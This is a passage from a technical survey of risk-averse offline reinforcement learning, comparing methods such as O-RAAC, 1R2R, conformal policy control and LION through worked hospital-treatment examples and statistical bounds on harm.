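| Half-Cheetah, medium | 9 (344) | 66 (341) | 252 (317) | 214 (331) |
| Half-Cheetah, expert | 100 (727) | 556 (1,010) | 695 (1,185) | 595 (1,180) |
| Walker, medium | −56 (727) | 31 (308) | 497 (1,257) | 751 (1,282) |
| Walker, expert | 1,028 (1,894) | 773 (1,870) | 670 (1,758) | 1,172 (2,006) |
| Hopper, medium | 674 (1,068) | 1,008 (1,098) | 1,108 (1,337) | 1,416 (1,482) |
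| Hopper, expert | 827 (1,211) | 606 (783) | 730 (1,304) | 980 (1,385) |

At q = 0.1, O-RAAC improved on the baseline's tail in all six cases, and its mean fell below the baseline's only on the medium Half-Cheetah records. Caution lowered the mean much less here than it did for the car, partly because an episode ends when Walker or Hopper falls over, so a robot that avoids falling keeps earning rewards.

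For Half-Cheetah, training at q = 0.25 gave better results in the worst tenth of episodes than training at 0.1. Results also varied less, with a standard deviation of 34 rather than 191 on the expert records. The critic may be least reliable at the lowest levels, which are the only ones that training at 0.1 uses. But the other two robots did better when trained at 0.1. The best q for training therefore isn't always the q the user cares about, and it is hard to predict whether it will be higher or lower.

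Without the imitation model, the tail average fell below 75 on five of the six datasets. In this method, aversion to variable outcomes did little to protect against model uncertainty.

Later comparisons have been less favourable to O-RAAC. It did poorly in every domain tested in *One Risk to Rule Them All*. Yoo and Woo (2025), in *Model Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, also got weak results from it, which they attribute to the imitation model keeping the policy too close to the recorded actions.

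### One tail level for luck and ignorance

1R2R, the algorithm introduced in *One Risk to Rule Them All*, trains several neural networks, each of which predicts a probability distribution over the next state. It has no imitation model.

1. Draw a set of possible next states from the networks' combined predictions.
2. Estimate the value of each.
3. Continue the simulation from a state in the worst fraction q of the set.

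A standard learning algorithm trains the policy on these pessimistic simulations and the real records. The possible next states after an action can differ widely either because the networks disagree, which happens where records are few, or because every network predicts a wide range of results. In both cases, the policy learns to avoid the action.

The paper illustrates this with a one-step problem. Plain averages favoured an action outside the range of the data. The action with the best mean inside that range had highly variable results. At q = 0.1, the method chose a third action that was well covered by the data and had less variable results.

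On the original D4RL robot tasks, which have no randomness, 1R2R was competitive with the best methods that maximise the mean. Removing the pessimistic step made the value estimates diverge on three of 12 datasets and lowered the scores on several others. The paper also tested 1R2R on problems with random outcomes, judging it by CVaR at 0.1 over episodes. In a currency-trading task, 1R2R and one other method had by far the best CVaR, while some methods with strong averages had poor CVaR.

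In a simulation of HIV treatment with two drugs, 1R2R again had one of the best results in the worst episodes. But RAMBO, which is pessimistic about the model and otherwise maximises the mean, did about as well, so this doesn't show that aversion to variable outcomes helped. The researchers also tuned q by running the policies in the simulated environment, as others did with N∧.

Merging the two kinds of risk can also mislead a hospital. Suppose treatments C and D are both expected to give patients 50 days at home, with normally distributed uncertainty. C is well tested, and its results vary between patients with a standard deviation of 20 days. D's results vary with a standard deviation of only 12 days, but D has few records, so its true mean is uncertain, with a standard deviation of 16 days. D's total standard deviation is √(12² + 16²) = 20 days, so C and D have the same CVaR at every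 q.

If the hospital treats 10,000 patients with C, the average will be very close to 50 days, because good and bad luck cancel out. With D, the average could plausibly be anywhere from 18 to 82 days, and a low average would harm the group as a whole. A hospital may accept chance variation between patients but want protection against uncertainty about how well a treatment works. It can't express this with a single q, because lowering q to steer the policy away from treatments like D also steers it away from treatments like C.

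The paper defends the single setting on the grounds that bad outcomes are worth avoiding whatever their source. It suggests measures with separate settings as future work.

### Risk over a whole episode and risk at every step

O-RAAC's tests measure risk over whole episodes, while 1R2R applies q at every step, and the same value can mean very different things in the two cases. Suppose patients can spend up to 90 days at home and treatment has two steps. In the first step, every patient has a 10% chance of a complication that reduces their time at home by 45 days. In the second, doctors choose between a safe drug that always reduces it by 10 days and a risky drug that reduces it by 40 days in 10% of cases and has no effect on it otherwise.

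| Measure | Safe drug | Risky drug |
|---|---|---|
| Mean | 75.5 | 81.5 |
| CVaR at 0.1 over the whole episode | 35 | 41 |
| CVaR at 0.1 applied at each step | 35 | 5 |

Over the whole episode, the worst tenth are the patients who had the first complication, since everyone else spends at least 50 days at home. In this group, the risky drug reduces time at home by only four days on average, so it is the better option.

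The step-by-step measure takes the worst tenth of results at the second step, a loss of 40 days, and then the worst tenth at the first, a loss of 45. That leaves five days, a result only one patient in 100 would have. With ten such steps, the measure would describe one patient in ten billion. *One Risk to Rule Them All* acknowledges that step-by-step risk can be too conservative and hard to interpret, but prefers it because it discourages the policy from leaving the data at any step.

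A different problem with whole-episode risk is that the preferred choice can change during treatment. Before treatment starts, the best plan is to give the risky drug at the second step to patients who have had the complication. But at that step, a doctor who looks only at what can still happen sees a 10% chance of ending with five days, and the same q now favours the safe drug. O-RAAC would also choose the safe drug, because its actor maximises the CVaR of the remaining reward from each recorded state. It therefore doesn't quite maximise the whole-episode measure that Armengol Urpí and colleagues used to judge it.

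To stick to the original plan, a policy has to account for what has already happened. *Provably Efficient Risk-Sensitive Offline Reinforcement Learning via Optimized Certainty Equivalents* (Wang, Lyu and colleagues, 2026) does this by adding a running budget to the state. The budget starts at a target total and falls by each reward received. Two patients in the same condition could then get different drugs because one had lost more days earlier. This follows from applying the risk measure to the whole episode, but doctors may find it hard to justify in practice.

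### Entropic risk and its demand for data

CVaR gives no weight to results above the tail. *Entropic risk* counts every result but gives bad ones exponentially more weight:

ρ(Z) = −(1/β) log E[e^(−βZ)].

A positive β means risk aversion, and a larger β means more of it. As β approaches 0, ρ approaches the mean. For small β, ρ is roughly the mean minus β/2 times the variance.

In the first example, treatment B scores 70 at every β. Treatment A scores 74 at β = 0.01, 54 at β = 0.05 and 30 at β = 0.1, so the preferred treatment changes from A to B at about β = 0.0225. Unlike q, β depends on the units of the outcome. If the outcome is measured in weeks at home instead of days, the change happens at about β = 0.16.

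Entropic risk also avoids the conflict between the two ways of measuring risk if later rewards are not discounted, because applying it at every step then gives the same answer as applying it once to the total. The answers differ when the discount factor γ is below 1.

Bahrami, Mortensen and Talebi (2026), in *Provably Efficient Offline Discounted Reinforcement Learning under Recursive Entropic Risk*, studied the step-by-step version with rewards between 0 and 1. They constructed a family of decision problems in which no method can reliably get within ε of the best policy unless the number of records is at least of the order of

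[S C / ((1 − γ) β² ε²)] × (e^(β/(1−γ)) + e^(−β/(1−γ)) − 2).

S is the number of states, and C is larger when the records cover the best policy's states and actions poorly. The required data grows exponentially in |β|/(1 − γ). The next table shows this growth at γ = 0.95, with everything else held fixed.

| β | Records needed, relative to maximising the mean |
|---|---|
| 0.1 | 1.4 times |
| 0.25 | 5.9 times |
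| 0.5 | 220 times |
| 1 | 1.2 million times |

The exponential factor in the bound comes from rare disasters. With a large β, a very bad result can dominate the average even if its probability is tiny, so the records must be extensive enough to show whether it ever happens. Mild risk aversion requires little extra data. Since 1/(1 − γ) is the largest possible total reward, the exponent is β times the range of possible totals. In the example with treatments A and B, the preference changes when β times the 80-day range is only 1.8, and the bound then requires about 30% more data than maximising the mean.

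The bound describes the worst case, so a particular hospital's problem may be much easier. Bahrami and colleagues also give a pessimistic algorithm and prove that a similar exponential amount of data is enough for it. That amount exceeds the lower bound by a factor of about 1/((1 − γ)d), where d is the share of time the best policy spends in its least visited state. With γ = 0.95 and the AI Clinician's 750 states, the factor is at least 15,000.

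### Separate settings for the tail and for estimation error

A method can also keep the two kinds of risk apart from the start. Wan, Li and Wu (2026), in *Pessimistic Risk-Aware Policy Learning in Contextual Bandits*, do this for problems with one decision per patient, which are called contextual bandits. For each candidate policy, they use importance weights to estimate the whole distribution of outcomes. They then choose the policy with the highest value of

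estimated risk measure − L × R.

R is a bound on the error in the estimated distribution. It depends on the failure probability δ and on how often doctors took the actions that the policy recommends. L is the most that the risk measure can change per unit of error in the distribution. For CVaR, L = D/q, where D is the range of possible outcomes. (The paper defines CVaR on the upper tail, so users who want to protect the worst-off need to apply it to the lower one, where L is the same.)

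The user can therefore set q and δ separately, but q also affects the penalty for estimation error. Reducing q from 1 to 0.1 makes the penalty ten times as large, whereas reducing δ from 0.05 to 0.001 increases it by only about a third. Since R shrinks in proportion to 1/√n for n patients, offsetting a tenfold increase takes 100 times as many patients.

In a trial that assigns two treatments by coin toss, with outcomes from 0 to 90 days and δ = 0.05, the simplest version of the bound for one fixed policy needs about 118,000 patients to bring the penalty down to five days at q = 1, and about 12 million at q = 0.1. At any given number of patients, the guarantee is much weaker for a narrow tail than for the mean. Wan and colleagues conclude that general risk measures are statistically no harder to handle than the mean, but this is true only of how fast the error shrinks as records accumulate.

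The method handles untried actions sensibly. If doctors never took the recommended action for some kind of patient, the standard version assumes the worst possible outcome for those patients instead of scoring the missing data as zero. However, like SPIBB, it requires the exact probability of each treatment, and the paper's main text reports no experiments.

Wang and colleagues reach a similar result for sequences of decisions. They use a family of measures called *optimized certainty equivalents*:

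OCE(Z) = the maximum over b of { b + E[u(Z − b)] }.

Here b is an amount the user counts on, and u is a function that assigns a value to the surplus or shortfall. For CVaR, u sets any surplus to zero and multiplies any shortfall by 1/q. With treatment A and q = 0.1, the best choice is b = 80. The average shortfall is 5% of 80, or four days, so the measure is 80 − 10 × 4 = 40, the same as in the first table. Other choices of u give the mean, entropic risk or a trade-off between mean and variance, so one algorithm works for all of these measures.

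The error bound grows with the steepness of the utility function u. For CVaR, the steepness is 1/q, where q is the fraction of worst outcomes being averaged, so the bound grows as the tail narrows. For entropic risk, the steepness grows exponentially with the number of steps.

### When the tail rests on a few results

These bounds are pessimistic, and the precision of tail estimates in practice depends on how outcomes are distributed. If outcomes follow a normal distribution, the average of the worst tenth has about 1.9 times the standard error of the mean, so matching the mean's precision takes just under four times as many patients.

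With 100 patients on treatment A, the standard error of the mean is 1.7 days and that of the CVaR at 0.1 is 17 days, the full factor of ten larger. This is because the CVaR estimate depends entirely on how many patients happened to have the complication. CVaR is hardest to estimate for rare disasters, which are the main reason to use it.

Off-policy evaluation makes the shortage worse. In the earlier example with ten treatment steps, only 107 of 1,000 test patients had a history that matched the candidate policy, so the worst tenth is about 11 people.

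Yoo and Woo respond by assuming that the estimated tail is wrong. Their method trains several critics and builds a set of plausible distributions around the most pessimistic one. Each distribution in the set has the lowest mean and the largest standard deviation that any critic estimated. The set grows when the critics disagree and shrinks when they agree. The actor then minimises the worst risk over the set. The user chooses q or another risk measure, and the critics' disagreement determines the allowance for model uncertainty. The user has one fewer setting to tune, but a hospital that wanted more protection against model uncertainty couldn't increase it directly.

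Yoo and Woo report 11.2% to 18.5% less risk than the best rival method in simulated currency trading with high leverage. The 18.5% figure comes from training for CVaR at 0.5, where the tail score was 557 against 454. But the score had a standard deviation of about 173 over only five training runs, so chance could explain much of the gain. The improvement was clearer with a measure that reweights all outcomes instead of using only the tail. In stock trading, where uncertainty was lower, training for CVaR at 0.5 left the tail score almost the same as the best rival's (31.2 against 30.9) and reduced the mean from 80 to 75.

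In a simulation of a drone flying through wind, the method trained for CVaR reached the goal in 88% of episodes and crashed in 12%. The same rival method reached it in 82% and crashed in 15%, while O-RAAC reached it in 23% and crashed in 68%. However, all the critics learn from the same records, so if a complication never appears in those records, the critics' estimates can be similar and still all be wrong.

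## Calibrating caution to a stated limit on harm

A tail level or a failure probability has a standard meaning. There is no natural unit for other caution settings, such as RaMDP's penalty weight κ or the limit λ on how far O-RAAC can adjust recorded actions. A hospital that accepts a certain complication in at most 5% of patients can't tell which value of κ would meet that limit. *Conformal calibration* finds a suitable value by measuring the harm at each setting on cases not used in training.

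### From a harm limit to a setting

Suppose a hospital tests every patient for an infection and wants to skip the test for those at low risk. A model gives each patient a risk score, and patients who score below a cut-off skip the test. A higher cut-off is less cautious because more patients skip the test. The harm is a missed infection, and the harm limit is 5% of all patients. The hospital has the records of 100 patients that it didn't use to train the model. All 100 had the test, so the hospital can count the infections each cut-off would have missed.

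| Cut-off | Patients who skip the test | Missed infections | Rate | Corrected rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0% | 0.99% |
| 0.05 | 25 | 1 | 1% | 1.98% |
| 0.10 | 45 | 4 | 4% | 4.95% |
| 0.15 | 58 | 5 | 5% | 5.94% |
| 0.20 | 70 | 9 | 9% | 9.90% |

The last column adds one imaginary patient with a missed infection. In general, the method keeps the boldest setting λ for which

(L₁(λ) + … + Lₙ(λ) + B) / (n + 1) ≤ h,

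where Lᵢ(λ) is the loss in case i, B is the largest possible loss and h is the harm limit (α in the papers). This is the rule of *Conformal Risk Control* (2022). Here it selects a cut-off of 0.10, which spares 45 patients the test. Without the correction, the hospital would choose 0.15.

The imaginary patient stands for the next real one. Suppose the hospital knew the results of all 101 patients and chose the highest cut-off with an average loss of at most 5%. If the patients are *exchangeable*, meaning that every order of arrival is equally likely, the new patient is equally likely to be any of the 101, so that patient's expected loss is at most 5%. The hospital doesn't actually know the new patient's result, so it assumes the worst and never chooses a higher cut-off than it would with full knowledge. A lower cut-off never misses more infections, so the new patient's expected loss is still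 at most 5%.

The last step of this argument fails if a more cautious setting can do more harm, as when underdosing is as dangerous as overdosing. *Conformal Risk Control* proves that the harm can then exceed the limit by an arbitrary amount. *Conformal Risk Control for Non-Monotonic Losses* (2026) shows that a guarantee is still possible if the selected setting is stable, meaning roughly that no single case influences it much.

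The correction also makes very strict limits impossible to meet with few records. With 100 cases, even a policy of testing everybody has a corrected rate of 0.99%. Meeting a limit of 0.1% requires at least 999 cases, with no harm in any of them. The rule can be stricter than necessary. *A uniform improvement to conformal risk control via a generalization of e-closure* (2026) identifies the part of the limit that the rule leaves unused and gives a method for using it.

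### Moving from a safe policy towards a bolder one

Treatment records are less informative than the infection tests, because they show only what happened under the treatment each patient received. *Conformal Policy Control* (Prinster, Fannjiang and colleagues, 2026) introduces a method, CPC, that gets around this by reweighting the records.

1. Take a baseline policy whose expected harm is within the limit, and an improved policy trained in any way.
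2. Form intermediate policies by capping the improved policy's probabilities at β times the baseline's, then rescaling them to add up to 1:
π_β(a|x) ∝ min( π_improved(a|x), β × π_baseline(a|x) ).
3. Give each calibration case its importance-sampling weight for π_β. Add an imaginary case with the largest possible weight and loss.
4. Raise β step by step from its lowest value, and stop when the weighted average loss exceeds the limit. Keep the last β that passed.

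Suppose the harm limit is a 5% complication rate. The baseline policy gives treatment A to 90% of patients and B to 10%, while the improved policy gives B to 80%. Of 1,000 calibration patients treated under the baseline, 900 received A, and 18 of them had a complication. The other 100 received B, and 8 of them had a complication.

| β | Patients given B | Estimated complication rate | Corrected rate |
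|---|---|---|---|
| 0.22 (the baseline) | 10% | 2.6% | 2.7% |
| 1 | 33% | 4.0% | 4.3% |
| 2 | 50% | 5.0% | 5.5% |
| 4 | 67% | 6.0% | 6.6% |
| 8 (the improved policy) | 80% | 6.8% | 7.5% |

The hospital keeps β = 1. For each patient, it draws a treatment from the improved policy. It always accepts A, accepts B with probability 1/8, and draws again after each rejection. A finer search would reach a β of about 1.5, with 43% of patients given B. With 10,000 calibration patients and the same complication rates, that share would rise to 49%.

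CPC searches upwards from the cautious end because picking the boldest of all the settings that pass would favour those whose harm looked low by chance. The guarantee is

expected harm ≤ h + max(h, B − h) × ε,

where ε measures the proportional change in the chosen β when one calibration case replaces another. With h = 0.05, B = 1 and ε = 0.02, the expected harm could be as high as 6.9%. In the example, one more complication among the patients given B would lower the highest acceptable β from 1.52 to 1.21, so ε may be far from negligible when few patients have received the bolder treatment.

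The guarantee also requires exact weights, which are simple to calculate when a single policy produced all the records. If the policy has changed several times in response to its own results, the exact weights involve every possible ordering of the cases, so Prinster and colleagues have to approximate them.

The experiments cover four tasks. The first tests a version of the calibration that sets a filter rather than a policy. A language model answered medical questions, and the filter removed claims with low confidence scores. The harm was the fraction of the remaining claims that were false. This fraction can rise when a stricter filter removes a true claim. Over 25 random splits of the data, the method kept the average harm at or below every limit tried and retained at least as many true claims as the alternatives, often many more.

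In the second task, CPC selected training examples for a prediction model, with a 20% limit on examples that broke an artificial rule. It met the limit on all three datasets. In some cases, the prediction model was more accurate than without the limit, plausibly because CPC wasted fewer selections on unusable examples.

In the third task, a small language model designed sequences of 32 symbols, a simulated version of protein design. Without CPC, over 80% of its new designs were soon infeasible. CPC controlled this rate, and when the limit was above 60%, the designs scored slightly better than those made without CPC. In the last task, a search for the highest point of a two-dimensional function, CPC stayed well below a limit of 40%, while a standard method exceeded it at all three of its caution settings.

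These results show that the calibration works when the harm is quick to measure and a failure does little damage. None of the tasks involves treating patients, and the limits in the three CPC tasks are far looser than a hospital would accept for a serious complication.

### A limit on average harm and a limit on the chance of exceeding it

A hospital that calibrates to 5% can still have a harm rate above 5%. *Theoretical Foundations of Conformal Prediction* (2024) explains that the guarantee is an average over the calibration data as well as the new case. If many hospitals each calibrated a cut-off on 100 patients, their harm rates would average at most 5%, but one might have 8% and another 2%. In the infection example, four misses in 100 patients and a uniform prior give a probability of about 0.43 that the true rate is above 5%.

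A high-probability limit restricts how often this happens:

P( harm rate of the chosen setting > h ) ≤ δ.

With h = 5% and δ = 0.1, at most one hospital in ten may exceed 5%. To meet this limit, the hospital in the example can test its cut-offs in order from the lowest and stop at the first failure. If the true rate were 5%, the probability of one miss or fewer in 100 would be 0.037, which is below δ, so the cut-off of 0.05 passes. The probability of four or fewer would be 0.44, so the cut-off of 0.10 fails. Under this stricter kind of limit, 25 patients therefore avoid the test instead of 45.

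Neither kind of limit implies the other. An average limit of 5% can be met even if a tenth of hospitals harm half their patients, provided the rest harm none. A high-probability limit with δ = 0.1 allows a tenth of hospitals to exceed 5% by any amount. Meeting an average limit of 0.5% would satisfy both, because if more than a tenth of hospitals exceeded 5%, the average would exceed 0.5%. But this stricter limit requires at least 199 calibration cases.

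*High Probability Risk Control for Online Policy Learning* (Guo, Prinster and colleagues, 2026) applies a high-probability limit on harm to policies that keep learning after deployment. In each round, the method estimates the harm at every candidate setting and adds the same margin to each estimate. The margin is meant to cover the worst underestimate among all the candidates with probability 1 − δ, so the user can pick any setting whose estimate plus margin is within the limit, with no further correction. If no setting meets the limit, the method uses a known safe policy.

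To find the margin, the method multiplies each record's contribution to the estimation error by a random number and notes the largest total error across the settings. It repeats this many times and takes the value that only a fraction δ of the results exceed. The guarantee is asymptotic, so it becomes exact only as the number of rounds grows without limit.

One experiment simulated breast cancer diagnosis with a 4% limit on missed cancers and δ = 0.1. It started with 50 cases and added 20 per round. Over 500 runs, the high-probability version had the lowest risk of any method and met its target. Another method, which reweighted each record separately, needed much more data before its average harm fell below the limit.

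But the asymptotic guarantee offers little assurance in the first rounds. Even if all 50 initial cases were cancers and could be used for calibration, a policy that misses 4% of cancers would have a 13% chance of missing none of them. That chance exceeds δ = 0.1, so counting misses alone could not establish the limit.

Guo and colleagues also repeated the medical question task with 1,000 random splits and δ = 0.2. The method Prinster and colleagues used limited average harm but exceeded the limit in too many splits. The high-probability version and an older method, Learn then Test, both met the target, but Learn then Test was much more conservative because it relied on looser bounds.

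### Calibrating a penalty in offline reinforcement learning

CPC treats each case as one decision. If it were applied to a long treatment, its weights would become as extreme as those in ordinary importance sampling. *UNIQ* (Upadhyay, 2026) uses conformal calibration in offline reinforcement learning without such weights, but it calibrates the scale of model uncertainty rather than harm.

UNIQ builds on implicit Q-learning (IQL), which estimates the value of each state using only recorded actions. The estimate depends on a setting between 0 and 1. At 0.5, the estimate is the average value of those actions, and as the setting nears 1, the estimate approaches the value of the best one. IQL uses the same setting in every state, while UNIQ lowers it in states where the value is uncertain.

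UNIQ measures model uncertainty by the standard deviation σ of several networks' estimates, as the switching method of Neggatu and colleagues does. A σ of 2 might be large in one task and small in another, so UNIQ uses held-out records to calculate how far each state's estimated value differs from the reward received plus the discounted value of the next state. It finds the level q̂ that a fraction 1 − δ of these errors stay below, and divides σ by q̂. If q̂ is 2, a state with σ = 4 has a ratio of 2 and gets a cautious setting, while a state with σ = 1 has a ratio of 0.5 and gets a bolder one.

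Upadhyay acknowledges that q̂ only rescales the uncertainty for a whole task and guarantees nothing about individual states. The user cannot specify a limit on harm either. UNIQ also shares a weakness with Neggatu and colleagues' method, because random variation between patients raises q̂ and so makes the policy less cautious.

On nine D4RL robot tasks, UNIQ averaged 85.2 over three training runs, compared with a published 81.6 for IQL. EDAC, which uses a much larger set of networks, reached 92.9. UNIQ also subtracts κσ from its value estimates, and κ still needs tuning for each task. In a single-run comparison, raising κ from 0 to 1 lowered UNIQ's score from 82.5 to 77.4 on one task and from 58.1 to 13.7 on another.

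The evidence that calibration helps comes from the second of these tasks, where the full method scored 59.3 and a version without q̂ scored 16.1. In the main comparison, however, the full method averaged 101.6 on the same task over three runs, including this one. The other two runs would have had to average about 123, more than any method scored on any task, so 59.3 and 101.6 probably don't measure the same thing.

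### Changing the caution setting after training

Most methods fix the degree of caution before training. In *User-Interactive Offline Reinforcement Learning*, Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2022) made it an input to the finished policy, which a user can change at any time. Their algorithm, LION, trains one network on simulated episodes to maximise

λ × predicted reward − (1 − λ) × squared distance from the baseline's action,

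with a new random λ for each episode. At λ = 0 the network imitates the baseline, and at λ = 1 it only pursues reward.

Swazinna and colleagues tested LION on 16 datasets from a simulated industrial plant, each with 100,000 recorded steps. On 13 of them, some value of λ matched or beat the best existing method. As λ increased, performance usually rose to a single peak and then fell. But policies trained separately with slightly different penalties often behaved very differently.

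Because the curve is smooth, the user can run a simple search that starts at λ = 0, raises it in steps of 0.05, and goes back one step when performance drops. On one dataset from a mediocre controller, this search stopped at 0.2 with a total reward of −70.8. The same kind of search over separately trained policies ended at −87.8.

Swazinna, Udluft and Runkler (2023), in *Automatic Trade-off Adaptation in Offline RL*, automated the search and compared seven strategies on 19 datasets. Stopping when performance first declined kept results close to or above the baseline throughout, but often ended the search too early. Continuing until performance fell below the baseline was almost as safe and found much better settings.

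Both strategies try each setting on the real system, and LION doesn't guarantee that the next step is safe. A factory may get a clear result within hours, but a hospital would need roughly 6,000 patients at each setting to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in survival from 74% to 72%, with a 5% risk of a false alarm. CPC also can't easily calibrate λ from old records, because it requires every action that is possible under one policy to be possible under the other, and LION's policies are deterministic.

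Hong, Kumar and Levine (2022), in *Confidence-Conditioned Value Functions for Offline Reinforcement Learning*, use the failure probability δ as the adjustable input. For each action, their method learns a lower bound on the value that should hold with probability 1 − δ. In its simplest form, the bound subtracts a penalty of

c × √( ln(1/δ) / n ),

where n is how often the action appears in that state and c is a constant. Suppose c = 3, one action has an estimated value of 10 from 100 records, and another has 12 from four records. At δ = 0.5 the bounds are 9.8 and 10.8, so the policy picks the rarer action. At δ = 0.01 they are 9.4 and 8.8, and it picks the common one.

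For a finite set of states, Hong and colleagues prove that some value of c makes the bounds hold in all states at once with probability at least 1 − δ. This guarantee still holds if the user changes δ without looking at the results. But it bounds the value of the best possible policy, not of the policy in use, so it doesn't show that the policy in use will beat the baseline. The bounds remain unproven for neural networks.

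The method can also adjust δ during use, favouring values whose predictions match the observed rewards. The printed formula instead gives the most weight to the values with the largest errors, presumably by mistake. No theorem covers a policy that changes δ in this way.

On 17 Atari games, using 1% of the available records, the adaptive version scored 59.1 and conservative Q-learning, a standard method with fixed caution, scored 56.9, but the confidence intervals overlapped. With records from the early part of another system's training, the adaptive version scored 77.8 and conservative Q-learning scored 65.8. Fixing δ reduced the adaptive version's score to 64.7, so most of the gain came from adjusting caution during play, which again requires live feedback.

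CPC is arguably the method most able to keep its guarantee when the user changes the harm limit, because β can be recalibrated without retraining either policy. However, the user has to choose the limit before seeing which settings pass. Trying several limits and keeping the one with the most attractive result brings back the selection problem that the upward search was designed to prevent.

### What the harm limit takes for granted

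A harm limit requires a baseline policy that already meets it. In the sepsis data of Gottesman and colleagues, about 21% of patients died under the doctors' baseline policy. A 10% limit on deaths would leave no safe policy to start from. With a limit of exactly 21%, CPC would often keep the baseline, because the correction pushes the baseline's estimated harm above the limit. CPC is better suited to cases where current practice is well within the limit, as with a rare side effect.

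The records must also measure the harm correctly, and CPC's reweighting can't correct for confounding. In the example with treatments A and B, the recorded complication rate under B is 8%. If 12% of all patients would have the complication under B, the true rate at β = 1 would be 5.3%, above the limit. A hospital also has to estimate the baseline's probabilities, as with SPIBB.

Exchangeability fails when one patient contributes several cases, because a frail patient can do badly at every step. Treating each patient's whole history as one case avoids this, but a hundred patients with ten decisions each then provide only 100 cases for the correction instead of 1,000. *Non-Exchangeable Conformal Risk Control* (2023) extends the method to non-exchangeable data.

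Even when patients are exchangeable, the limit applies to the average rate of harm. If 10% of patients are frail and 40% of them suffer the harm, while only 1% of the others do, the overall rate is 4.9% and the policy passes. Prinster and colleagues say that their guarantee suits decisions about a population better than decisions about an individual, and that protecting each kind of patient requires more assumptions or wider margins.

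The patient population must also stay stable. If the infection in the first example became twice as common at every risk score, the cut-off of 0.10 would miss about 8% instead of 4%. CPC wouldn't correct for this, because it accounts for changes in the policy but not in the patients. Prinster and colleagues suggest monitoring for such shifts and recalibrating, but when the harm is death within 90 days, the newest usable calibration case is three months old.

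## What moving the threshold does to average and worst results

A simple model shows how much average value a stricter threshold gives up and how much harm it prevents.

### A model with a correct posterior

Suppose a policy makes many separate decisions, each between the baseline action (current practice) and one alternative. The true gains from choosing the alternative follow a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1, so half the alternatives are better than the baseline. The records give an estimate of each gain, with normal noise of variance 1.

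In a hospital, one unit of gain could mean five more survivors per hundred patients. If the baseline's survival rate is already known and survival has a standard deviation of 0.4, estimates based on 64 patients per alternative would have this much noise.

Because the noise is as wide as the spread of true gains, Bayes' rule halves every estimate. An estimate of x gives a posterior with mean x/2 and standard deviation 0.707. The null probability is below α when x/2 > 0.707z, where z is the normal quantile of 1 − α. Over all decisions, x/2 also has a standard deviation of 0.707, so the policy departs at exactly a fraction α of them. Adding up the posterior means at those decisions gives

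expected gain per decision = 0.707 φ(z),

where φ is the standard normal density. Null probabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 1 in this model. Those below α therefore average α/2, which is the share of departures that do harm.

| α | Expected gain per decision | Share of departures that do harm | Expected loss from those departures, per decision |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.282 | 25% | 0.058 |
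| 0.1 | 0.124 | 5% | 0.0015 |
| 0.05 | 0.073 | 2.5% | 0.0003 |
| 0.01 | 0.019 | 0.5% | 0.00001 |

The gains in the second column already account for the losses in the last. Lowering α from 0.5 to 0.05 reduces the gain by about 74% and the loss by more than 99%. In the hospital, the gain falls from 1.4 extra survivors per hundred patients to 0.4.

Lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.1 reduces average gain by about 3 units for each unit of loss avoided, and lowering it further to 0.01 reduces average gain by about 70 units for each additional unit of loss avoided.

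The average is highest at α = 0.5, where any positive expected gain is enough to justify a change. *Optimizing Returns from Experimentation Programs* (Sudijono, Ejdemyr and colleagues, 2024) applies the same model to experiments at Netflix, and its general formula also gives 0.282 for this case. It concludes that, if experiments cost nothing, the company should accept changes on much weaker evidence than the usual 0.05. *A Decision Theoretic Approach to A/B Testing* (2017) had found a similar result in data from eBay, where the best threshold was 0.45. But a company can usually reverse a bad change to a website, so these thresholds may be too lenient for a hospital, where a bad decision can kill a patient.

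### How records and the baseline change the cost

Let s² be the noise variance divided by the variance of the true gains. When the average gain from departing is zero, the fraction of the best possible expected gain that remains at a given α is

exp(−z²s²/2).

More patients reduce s² in proportion, so the cost of caution falls quickly.

| Patients per alternative | s² | Gain at α = 0.5 | Gain at α = 0.05 | Share given up |
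|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 4 | 0.178 | 0.001 | 99.6% |
| 64 | 1 | 0.282 | 0.073 | 74% |
| 256 | 0.25 | 0.357 | 0.254 | 29% |
| 1,024 | 0.0625 | 0.387 | 0.356 | 8% |

With 16 patients per alternative, a policy at α = 0.05 departs from the doctors' choices about once in 2,000 decisions. This helps explain why ESRL barely departed from them in sepsis records with about four observations per state and action.

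The quality of the baseline determines how much a policy can gain by departing from it. The next table again uses 64 patients and varies the average gain from departing.

| Average gain from departing | Gain at α = 0.5 | Gain at α = 0.05 | Amount given up |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1 (good baseline) | 0.025 | 0.002 | 0.024 |
| 0 | 0.282 | 0.073 | 0.209 |
| +1 (weak baseline) | 1.025 | 0.683 | 0.342 |

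A strict threshold removes 94% of the gain when the baseline is good and 33% when it is weak, but a good baseline leaves little gain to lose. The absolute loss is 14 times as large with the weak baseline, which fits the SPIBB simulations where standard learning did best against a weak baseline.

A null probability accounts for the quality of the baseline through the prior, but an ordinary p-value does not, so the best p-value threshold changes from case to case. By Sudijono and colleagues' formula, when the average gain is −1, the best one-sided p-value threshold is about 0.02 with 16 patients, 0.16 with 64 and 0.31 with 256. The best α for the null probability is 0.5 in all three cases.

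### One bad decision and a bad policy

A strict α makes any particular group of patients less likely to get a worse treatment. At α = 0.5, one decision in eight is a harmful departure, compared with about one in 800 at α = 0.05. Whether a strict α also makes the whole policy safer depends on how the errors are related.

Suppose a policy makes 100 equally weighted decisions with independent errors. At α = 0.5, the total gain averages 28, with a 5% chance of falling below about 18. At α = 0.05, it averages 7, with a 5% chance of falling below about 2. The strict policy is worse on both measures because gains reliably outweigh losses over so many independent decisions.

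If all 100 decisions depend on the same uncertain fact, such as whether a drug works in this kind of patient, they succeed or fail together. The chance that the whole policy is worse than the baseline is then 12.5% at α = 0.5 and about 0.1% at α = 0.05, so a stricter threshold does protect against a bad policy here. Real treatment policies lie between these cases.

### Why caution often raises the average too

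In this model, any α below 0.5 lowers the average result. Yet in many experiments, cautious methods beat bold ones both on average and in their worst runs. The results differ because the model's posterior is correct and so has already shrunk every estimate by the right amount, while many real methods pick the highest raw estimate.

Suppose the doctors are good, so the average alternative has a true gain of −1, and there are ten alternatives in each state. The spread of true gains is still 1, and 16 patients per alternative give a noise variance of 4. The alternative with the highest estimate has an estimated gain of +2.4 on average, but its true gain is −0.3 on average. This is the optimizer's curse, which arises even when errors in the individual estimates average zero, as *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions* (2026) points out.

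A method without a prior calculates the null probability from the raw estimate alone, which makes it the same as a one-sided p-value.

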